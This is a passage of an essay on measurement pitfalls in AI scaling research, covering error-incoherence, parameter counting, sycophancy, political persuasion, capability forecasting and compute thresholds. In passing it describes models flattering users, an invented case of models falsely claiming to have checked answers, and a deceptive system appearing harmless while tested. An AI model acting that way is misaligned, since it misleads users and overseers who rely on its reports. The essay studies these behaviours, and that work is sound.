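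In reply, one of the researchers conceded that calling the phenomenon "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher added that people might also take coherence to mean making few errors, or making errors of the same kind within a single long answer, and that the study had measured neither. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. In a later reply, a researcher apologized for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper although far more people would probably read it.

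Hägele and colleagues then revised both. They renamed the measure "error-incoherence", and they now explain in the blog post that they care about what errors look like, not how often they occur. In one of its section headings, they describe an "inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence". They first called their results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and in the revised post they call them "a piece of evidence". They also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a paragraph on the limits of the method, which works only where researchers can specify the right answer or the intended behavior.

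The new term, "error-incoherence", is clearly better, but the revised paper also uses it for the 2023 survey, where it doesn't fit. Hägele and colleagues obtained the survey's "error-incoherence" by reversing its coherence rankings. The people who made those rankings had judged whether a crow or a company pursues consistent goals, without seeing a list of errors or being asked about variance. "Incoherence" in its everyday sense was a fair description of that survey.

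The new term also doesn't explain what causes the inconsistency. A LessWrong post written in response to the study distinguishes three ways for a model to go wrong. It may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up information it needed, or understand the situation and still make a bad choice. The writer suggests testing for the first by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the model then behaves properly, it had lost track of the instruction. The writer expects this to account for most of the measured incoherence, but hadn't yet run the test.

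### Did "intelligence" need the same repair?

The word "intelligence" may have done little harm. Hägele and colleagues had already warned that size is an imperfect proxy, and within each family the larger models got more questions right. They also found that the relationship between intelligence and incoherence is inconsistent, so a reader who misunderstands "intelligence" has no simple law to misapply. The word "incoherence" did more harm, because it made a nearly perfect model sound confused.

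But the question in the study's title is how misalignment scales with "intelligence". People who worry about that question are thinking of future systems that reason and plan better than today's, and adding parameters is only one way to build them, as the Qwen3 results show. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes with different amounts of post-training, and accuracy rose noticeably faster with size when the models had learned to reason before answering. A result about parameter count does not show how that extra training affects the consistency of errors. The revised abstract, in reporting that error-incoherence sometimes rises with size, still refers to "larger, more capable models", which combines a fact about size with a claim about ability.

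When the survey came out in 2023, one commenter wanted to replace the label "intelligence" on that axis because the word makes people think of a mathematics professor in an ivory tower. The commenter preferred "capability", meaning how good something is at "going out into the world and getting more of what it wants". AI companies are trying to improve capability in this sense, and a system with enough of it is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess.

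This seems right as a guide to what matters for safety, but labeling the survey question "capability" would have caused even more confusion, because the word would have had two nearly opposite meanings. The instructions had already told raters that the question was about capability, and then told them to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. That effectiveness is largely what the commenter means by "capability".

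Capability in the commenter's sense also partly includes coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with a total of 10 that applies 80 percent of it has an effective capability of 8. One with a total of 50 that applies only 40 percent has 20, so it gets more done despite being less coherent. Incoherence alone is therefore no reason for comfort. But if researchers plotted effective capability against coherence, the multiplication alone would tend to make the two rise together, and the experiment would again be partly circular.

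The researchers could have avoided this by calling each quantity by its own name. For example, they could have reported that in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, models with more parameters made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions a larger share of the remaining error came from inconsistency. They could have described the survey as a study of opinions and the toy experiment as a study of small networks that imitate a program. Their findings would have been the same, though the title would have been less exciting.

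Lipton and Steinhardt explain that it is best to do this early, because once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later researchers will confuse some readers whether they keep it or replace it.

### The case for measuring anyway

In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers gave probably the best defense of the study. Scaling laws for loss often hold from toy systems to the largest models, and much of the recent progress in AI depends on this. The researcher therefore expects simple, measurable definitions, and trends in those measurements, to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Sohl-Dickstein had made a related argument in 2023, using his former field, computational neuroscience, as an example. The field was full of brilliant theories that contradicted one another, and they lasted for years because nobody had the data to refute them.

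The belief that smarter systems will be more consistent had rested mostly on written arguments, and the study at least produced measurements that could have supported or contradicted it. A commenter also partly connected the technical meaning of incoherence to the ordinary one. An AI that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal will normally know the best way to reach it and have no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Errors with high variance are then some evidence that a system is not this kind of AI. RobertM replied that a deceptive system could look incoherent but friendly for as long as people were testing it.

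The defense is stronger for "error-incoherence" than for "intelligence". Scaling laws succeeded with exactly defined quantities, compute or parameters on one side and loss on the other, and their predictions didn't depend on calling any of these intelligence. Error-incoherence is defined just as exactly. To measure intelligence, however, Hägele and colleagues use parameter counts for the language models and toy models, and the average opinion of five people for the survey.

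## Comparing and replicating studies that measure intelligence differently

Within a single study, a reader can look up how each chart measures intelligence. Comparing studies is harder. If two teams use "intelligence" for different quantities, or for the same quantity in models that differ in other ways, one team's result can seem to refute the other's when both are correct.

### Two sound studies that disagree

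Here is an invented example. Three language models sometimes claim to have checked an answer when they haven't:

| Model | Pre-training compute | Test score | Trials with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^24 FLOP | 50 | 10% |
| B | 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 14% |
| C (newer post-training) | 10^24 FLOP | 65 | 16% |

One team defines intelligence as pre-training compute and tests models A and B, where B was trained with ten times as much compute as A. False claims rise from 10 percent for A to 14 percent for B, so the team reports that more intelligent models make more false claims. Another team uses the same definition but can no longer get access to A, so it compares B with model C, which was also trained with a tenth of B's compute. This time false claims fall from 16 percent for C to 14 percent for B, and the team reports that the finding failed to replicate.

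Neither team made a mistake. If we plot false claims against test score instead, all three models fall on a straight line, and each extra point of score goes with another 0.4 percentage points of false claims. A team that defined intelligence as test score could therefore report that B and C, the two models from the failed replication, confirm the original result.

If both papers had used the term "pre-training compute", readers would probably have asked what else differed between the models. Readers are less likely to ask this when the term is "intelligence", because it seems to cover everything that matters about a model's ability.

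The straight line doesn't prove that ability causes the false claims, though. The newer post-training may have improved C's answers and separately taught it to sound thorough. If C is model A with the newer post-training, researchers could check by giving B the same treatment. If B's score then rises to 75, the line predicts false claims in 20 percent of trials. A very different rate would count against ability as the cause.

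### How Kaplan and Chinchilla counted parameters

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. disagreed about how developers should divide extra compute between parameters and text. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. Under Hoffmann's, usually called the Chinchilla rule, the developer should use about 10 times as much of each. If C is compute, the best model size grows as C^0.73 under Kaplan's rule and as C^0.50 under Hoffmann's.

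Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of this disagreement to the meaning of N. Hoffmann's team counted all of a model's parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which are the numbers a model uses to convert each token into a form the rest of the network can process. The difference is negligible in a large model but enormous in a small one. Pearce and Song estimate it with the formula

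total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. A model with 10,000 parameters by Kaplan's count has about 1.03 million in total, and one with a million has about 5.7 million. So a model that grows a hundredfold by Kaplan's count has grown less than sixfold by Hoffmann's. At a billion parameters, the embeddings add only about 5 percent. Because C = 6ND, the compute figures had the same gap.

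To see whether this could explain why the two rules differ, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial results for 20 models in the range of sizes Kaplan's team had studied. When they left out the embeddings, the exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

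Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the same disagreement with over 900 training runs. They started from a close imitation of Kaplan's setup and changed one thing after another:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
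| Also match the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no such schedule | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had corrected that published figure for the number of tokens processed per step. The uncorrected figure was 0.88. During warmup, the early part of training, the program gradually increases the size of its adjustments. Kaplan's team used the same length of warmup for every model, so small models were often still warming up when they had used up their compute.

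Counting explains 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34 in this series, so it was an important cause but far from the only one. The long warmup and the untuned settings were flaws in the experiment, which clearer terms would not have fixed. Hoffmann's team had blamed the learning rate schedule, which turned out to matter little. (There is also a third definition of N here, because Porian and colleagues counted the last layer but still left out the embeddings.)

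The two teams' figures for loss are also hard to compare. Pearce and Song report an exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan's team and 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla data. Kaplan's figure describes how the whole loss falls, while the Chinchilla figures describe only the part above the minimum that any model could reach. When Pearce and Song used Kaplan's model sizes, way of counting and type of curve, the Chinchilla formula gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

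### Disagreements with other causes

Some replications fail even though everyone means the same thing by every term. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula for loss that Hoffmann's team had fitted. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, using each dot's position for the model's size and compute and its color for the loss. Their own fit was

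L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2085 / D^0.37

Hoffmann's formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens of text per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, and the team's other two methods supported that ratio. The new fit also gives about 20. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors it should have added. The paper had also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the printed formula less accurate.

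In the earlier comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla, the corrected formula reduces the loss added by Gopher's limited training text from 0.25 to 0.13. Chinchilla still has a lower predicted loss than Gopher, but the gap shrinks from about 0.06 to about 0.03.

Even when the fitting program works properly, different formulas can fit the same data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for formulas that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, these formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Two teams could therefore publish very different forecasts from the same data even if they agreed on every definition.

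Some counting errors are less serious. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the sizes of the models' layers. The mismatch is as large as 15.2 percent, but the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter holds whichever count one uses. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, the exponent for parameters in the loss formula stays the same. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changes the exponent, because it distorts the counts of small models more than those of large ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every count by up to 40 million, the exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out the embeddings is closer to this second kind of error.

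Readers often can't check which kind of error they are dealing with. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or FLOP, 23 didn't describe how they fitted their curves, and only 19 provided their analysis code. These papers study the effects of scale, so I wouldn't expect better reporting in papers that use compute only as a stand-in for intelligence.

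### Sycophancy and model size

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of what is true. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user who stated an opinion, for instance about politics, and asked the models for their own opinion. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that agreement with the user in that study rose with model size, up to 52 billion parameters.

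In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and got a different result. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models showed little or no sycophancy, and that only later models with instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) clearly agreed with the user. Sycophancy did not increase with size among the base models.

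Both studies measured intelligence by model size, so different definitions of "intelligence" can't explain the conflict. The exact wording of the prompt and the choice of statistic apparently can't explain it either, since nostalgebraist tried alternatives for both and the results barely changed. The companies had trained their models differently, and a trend in one family doesn't have to appear in another.

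Wei and colleagues did find the trend in a third family, Google's PaLM. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8 percent, and going from 62 to 540 billion increased it by another 10.0 percent. But instruction tuning alone increased it by 26.0 percent in the smallest model. They also suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. In that case, part of the rise would come from better comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree with the user.

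"Sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Yao and colleagues studied two of them in 13 versions of open models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. In one test, the question included a claim that a wrong answer was right, and in the other, the user objected after the model answered.

They also separated how far a user's claim shifts a model's odds from how strongly those odds favored the model's original answer. Suppose a base model gives the right answer odds of 2.7 to 1 over a wrong one, and its post-trained version gives it 12 to 1. If a user's claim divides both odds by 4.5, the base model switches to the wrong answer, while the post-trained model still favors the right one by 2.7 to 1. Counting changed answers would make the base model look more sycophantic, although the claim reduced both models' odds by the same factor.

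Every base model already gave weight to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable person's. Base models mostly didn't give in to a plain objection, but every post-trained version did. A base model and its post-trained versions have the same pre-training compute, so pre-training compute alone can't explain this difference.

These results help explain why some researchers trace sycophancy to pre-training and others to post-training. They don't settle the conflict between Perez and nostalgebraist, because Yao and colleagues tested questions with right answers rather than questions of opinion, and didn't compare models of very different sizes.

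### Separating scale from post-training in persuasion

Research on political persuasion gives a cleaner example. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 British adults talk with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with a control group's.

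Across all the models, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion. To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers post-trained a set of open models in the same way, and the increase among these was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no increase.

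Four of the companies' models show why:

| Model | Estimated pre-training compute | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.05 points |

This is almost the same as the invented example, but with real models. A team that compared the older GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 would conclude that persuasion rises with compute, while a team that used the newer GPT-4o would conclude that it falls. Persuasiveness doesn't consistently rise with general capability across the four models either. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, but GPT-4.5 was clearly more persuasive. Persuasion seems to depend partly on something other than compute and general capability.

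One of the study's experiments also makes it harder to separate post-training from inference. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a small Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor picked the best. This raised the small model's persuasion from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The researchers class the method as post-training, but it also multiplies the computation used for each reply.

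The study calls its measure of scale "effective" compute, but for nearly all open models the figure is 6ND, with no adjustment for better methods. Llama 3 405B, for example, gets 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A reader who took the term in its usual sense would think the researchers had adjusted for differences in training methods.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people and found that the best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The study measured scale by model size and used single written messages rather than conversations, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results above. The larger models' advantage seemed to come only from writing coherently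 and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both.

### What to report

The simplest remedy is to name the quantity on the axis. If a paper reports that "persuasion rises with pre-training compute among identically post-trained models", another team knows exactly how to test the claim.

Researchers should also report the main quantities separately, even if they use only one of them in their analysis. For the three invented models, a report might look like this:

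| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 80 billion | 250 billion | 80 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.1 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training | Older method | Older method | Newer method |
| Inference budget per answer | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Capability score | 50 | 60 | 65 |
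| False claims | 10% | 14% | 16% |

This table makes it clear that comparing B and C does not replicate the comparison of A and B. B and C differ in both scale and post-training, whereas A and B differ in scale but not post-training. A and C differ in post-training but not scale.

Each entry needs a short explanation. For parameters, researchers should say whether they included embeddings and, for a mixture-of-experts model, how many parameters the model uses per token. For post-training, they should describe the method and give its compute if they know it, because post-training can now use more compute than pre-training. Li and colleagues offer a longer checklist for scaling studies, which also covers training settings and curve fitting.

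The last step is to repeat the analysis with a second measure, such as a capability score in place of compute. This takes almost no extra work once the table exists. If the behavior rises with both measures, the finding is less likely to depend on the choice of measure. If it rises with one and falls with the other, which a single chart would not show, the researchers should not summarize the finding as a result about intelligence.

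To avoid circularity, the capability score should come from different questions than those used to measure the behavior. A mathematics test would also be more informative than a knowledge test. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. A knowledge test might therefore barely reflect C's newer post-training and would add little to an analysis based on compute.

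### When developers keep the figures secret

One objection is that AI companies don't publish most of these numbers. This was already a problem when Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) complained, in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, that nobody could fully separate the gains from better designs, more text and more computing power. At least five of the ten models they reviewed had learned from a collection of books that could no longer be downloaded.

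Outsiders can still fill in part of the table by measuring capability themselves and, often, setting the inference budget. They can also use open models whose parameters and training tokens are public, and post-train them identically, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But open models are usually behind the best closed ones, and some trends reverse at larger scale.

To reduce the expense of testing many open models, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose which ones to test. It recovered nearly the same curves with about 20 percent of the full testing budget. For closed models, researchers can learn something about post-training, even if the compute is unknown, by comparing two versions that probably share a base model, such as the two versions of GPT-4o.

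Researchers who have to rely on estimates of compute should repeat the analysis with a high and a low value. The persuasion study's estimate for GPT-4.5 is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Persuasion rose by 1.89 points between the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which is about 2.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute with the higher estimate and more than 8 with the lower one.

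## Extrapolating from compute to more intelligent systems

Most people who ask how intelligence affects an AI model's behavior want to know about models that nobody has built yet. Forecasting that "smarter AI will do X" takes two steps. The first is to predict ability from compute, for example that a training run of a certain size will produce a model that can write a long program. The second is to predict X from ability, where X might be deceiving people or making erratic mistakes. Plotting X directly against compute combines the two steps, so readers can't tell how much the forecast depends on each.

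### Two steps, two slopes

In the invented example of models that falsely claim to have checked an answer, each extra point of test score went with 0.4 percentage points more false claims, and ten times the compute added 10 points of score. The slope against compute is the product of the two:

10 × 0.4 = 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute

Extending the trend through models A and B to 10^26 FLOP therefore gives 18 percent. The developers of the new model might also use the newer post-training, which added 15 points to the test score at 10^24 FLOP. If it adds as much at 10^26 FLOP, the expected score is 85, and the trend on test score predicts 24 percent.

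These forecasts are consistent because the 18 percent applies to a model with the older post-training and the 24 percent to one with the newer. Publishing the 18 percent as a forecast for "more intelligent models" would be a mistake, because a trend measured against compute covers only the effect of more compute under the same recipe, not systems that became more able in some other way.

A trend measured against test score can also mislead. Suppose the developers of model B raise its score from 60 to 70 by letting it think for longer. Its training compute hasn't changed, so the trend on compute still predicts a rate of 14 percent, while the trend on test score predicts 18. But the model may use the extra time to check its answers, and then the rate could fall below 14. Before choosing a trend, a forecaster has to know how developers will improve the next system and whether that method affects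 X.

Heim and Koessler describe a longer chain between compute and the risk a model poses. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. In the simplest case, where each quantity affects only the next and every relation is linear, three correlations of 0.8 leave a correlation of about 0.51 between compute and risk, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variance in risk. The link between capability and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

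### Trends that turn around

In 2022 researchers held a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, models had to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $900 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and he wins. Taking the bet was still a bad decision. But in all the worked examples before the question, the good decisions had also turned out well, so a model could easily learn the wrong rule, that a bet was right if it won. Small models mostly guessed, while larger ones followed the wrong rule and scored lower.

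Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the eleven winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. Results still got worse with scale on only four tasks. On six, results fell and then rose, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. Wei and colleagues suggested that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task that medium-sized models are just good enough to solve and the largest models can ignore. Heim and Koessler likewise note that more scale restored the usual relationship on some tasks but not all.

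More compute made the models more capable throughout, so the first step of the forecast held. The second step failed because greater capability led first to wrong answers and later to right ones. Someone who had tested only the models below the turning point could not have predicted this change.

A trend that Hägele and colleagues found in error incoherence could reverse in a similar way. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more inconsistent on the hardest exam questions and less inconsistent on easy ones. Today's hardest questions will be easy for a much better model. If its errors on them then behave like errors on easy questions do now, inconsistency on those questions will start to fall. But people will also give that model harder questions, and inconsistency may keep rising on those.

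### Predicting results on particular tasks

Developers can predict a model's loss much better than its score on any one test. For multiple-choice tests, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained part of the reason in 2024. Loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20 percent and the most tempting wrong one 10 percent, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two answers 30 and 35 percent. Its loss is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to forecast how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

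In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues examined how often a simple trend connects loss with results on a task, and found a close fit in only 39 percent of the cases they reviewed. In the others, results got worse, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the pattern completely.

Some extrapolations from compute have been accurate. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that their curves for the best score at a given level of compute fit newer models well on four of six benchmarks.

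Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small language models would acquire induction, which here means noticing that a sequence has occurred earlier in the text and copying what came next. The prediction did not rely on compute. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting values. All 30 had used the same compute at any given step, but they acquired induction at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

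Howe forecasts induction from a simpler component that it depends on, which lets the model look back at the previous token. When a score for that component passed 0.10, Howe predicted that induction would follow 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe publicly recorded this rule before testing it on new models. The prediction was right for all ten models with a wider network and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms on six models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. A rule based on loss ranked the original 30 models just as accurately but typically gave 50 steps of warning, compared with 975 for the rule based on the component's score.

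The rule failed in other experiments. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the wait between the component forming and the ability appearing. The component tended to form about 84 percent of the way to induction, so Howe replaced the fixed wait with a proportion. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the component formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the original rule gave ten false alarms. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behavior.

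These models have only two layers, and researchers already understood how induction works. The forecasts also cover only the rest of one training run, not the next generation of models. Still, Howe's experiment shows that abilities that seem to appear without warning can have a measurable precursor, although nobody knows what that precursor would be for most of the abilities people worry about.

### A capability index that sped up

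The biggest recent break in a trend came with reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which doesn't use release dates or compute, so assumptions about them did not produce the steady rise or the break.

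If the older trend had continued until June 2026, the best model would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. A forecast based on training compute would probably have been too low as well. If the training compute of the best models had grown fourfold a year throughout, the long-run rate Heim and Koessler give, each tenfold increase would have come with a gain of about 10 points before the break and 23 after. In fact, GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

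In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checked how well each predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a fixed date. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for each type of model, did best overall. But on any one measure several curves that bend upward did about as well, and those would give very different forecasts for 2030.

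The fourth measure, a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that showed faster progress consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. People who read the index as a measure of intelligence could easily conclude that models were improving faster at everything.

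Researchers can't yet attribute the break to a single cause. Over the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more inference compute and trained them to write out their reasoning. The date and size of the break are also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and estimated it at 90 percent, whereas going from 6 to 14 points a year is an acceleration of more than 130 percent.

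Using the index to predict anything else requires the second step, from ability to X. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, other things people care about need not rise in proportion to index points. The page also says that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months. This is encouraging, but both measures rely heavily on programming, so they could be distorted in the same way.

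Extrapolating to ordinary work looks less reliable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the top two on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the organization's standard for employees.

The newer trend predicts a best score of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 166 to 176. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so a score calculated with the new method could match or miss the forecast partly because of that change.

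### What went wrong with biological anchors

The best-known forecast built on compute is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model and when developers would be able to use that much. To estimate the first, she weighted and combined several reference points, or anchors, from biology, including the computation performed by a human brain and the total performed by all animal brains over the history of evolution. For the second, she projected spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

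*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment, says a date that late is no longer plausible. It credits Cotra with foreseeing that compute would drive progress and roughly how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. Using a review by John Crox, it traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make each FLOP about 1.3 times as effective every year, when the actual factor was about 3. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, and algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of that difference, measured in orders of magnitude.

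Such forecasts are sensitive to the annual growth rate. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the span in the reassessment, takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a later date than this calculation. When Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 successor to her model, the estimated date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only after Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate.

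Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from one paper on image recognition. By 2019, developers needed about 1/44 as much compute to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, which is an improvement in efficiency of about 70 percent a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers can work directly toward a narrow benchmark, which they couldn't do for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

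Cotra's adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. The reassessment explains that measured progress is slow for an easy target like AlexNet's accuracy, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the advantage of Transformers over older networks grew with scale. Cotra forecast FLOP fairly well but badly underestimated how much ability each FLOP would produce.

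There may have been a second error at the same step. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on how other technology compares with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provided little information about the algorithms of 2020. If he is right, correcting the growth rate alone would leave the starting point unsupported.

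Some critics had noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters, and called the algorithm figure doubtful. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model's forecasts were too certain because it used single values for uncertain growth rates that could change. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

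The corrected factor of 3 may need revising too. It matches an estimate that was based on models from 2012 to 2023 and, as MIRI notes, focused on pre-training. MIRI's own figures for 2023 to 2025 include post-training and are much higher. They can't simply replace the 3 in Cotra's model, because they measure how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, and reaching a new ability for the first time may be harder. Still, a forecast revised today should treat the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain.

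### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators also extrapolate from compute, because they write rules for models that don't exist yet. The EU's AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26. A 2023 executive order by President Biden also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

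| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Compute that counts | All training compute; a recital lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The model counts as a frontier model |

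Neither total includes the compute a finished model uses to answer users, so letting the model reason for longer doesn't bring it closer to a threshold.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever the best models improve, but the threshold stays the same until the European Commission amends it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In California, developers of frontier models have to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework.

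In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and soon go out of date. She preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes and a measure of risk that doesn't depend on compute alone.

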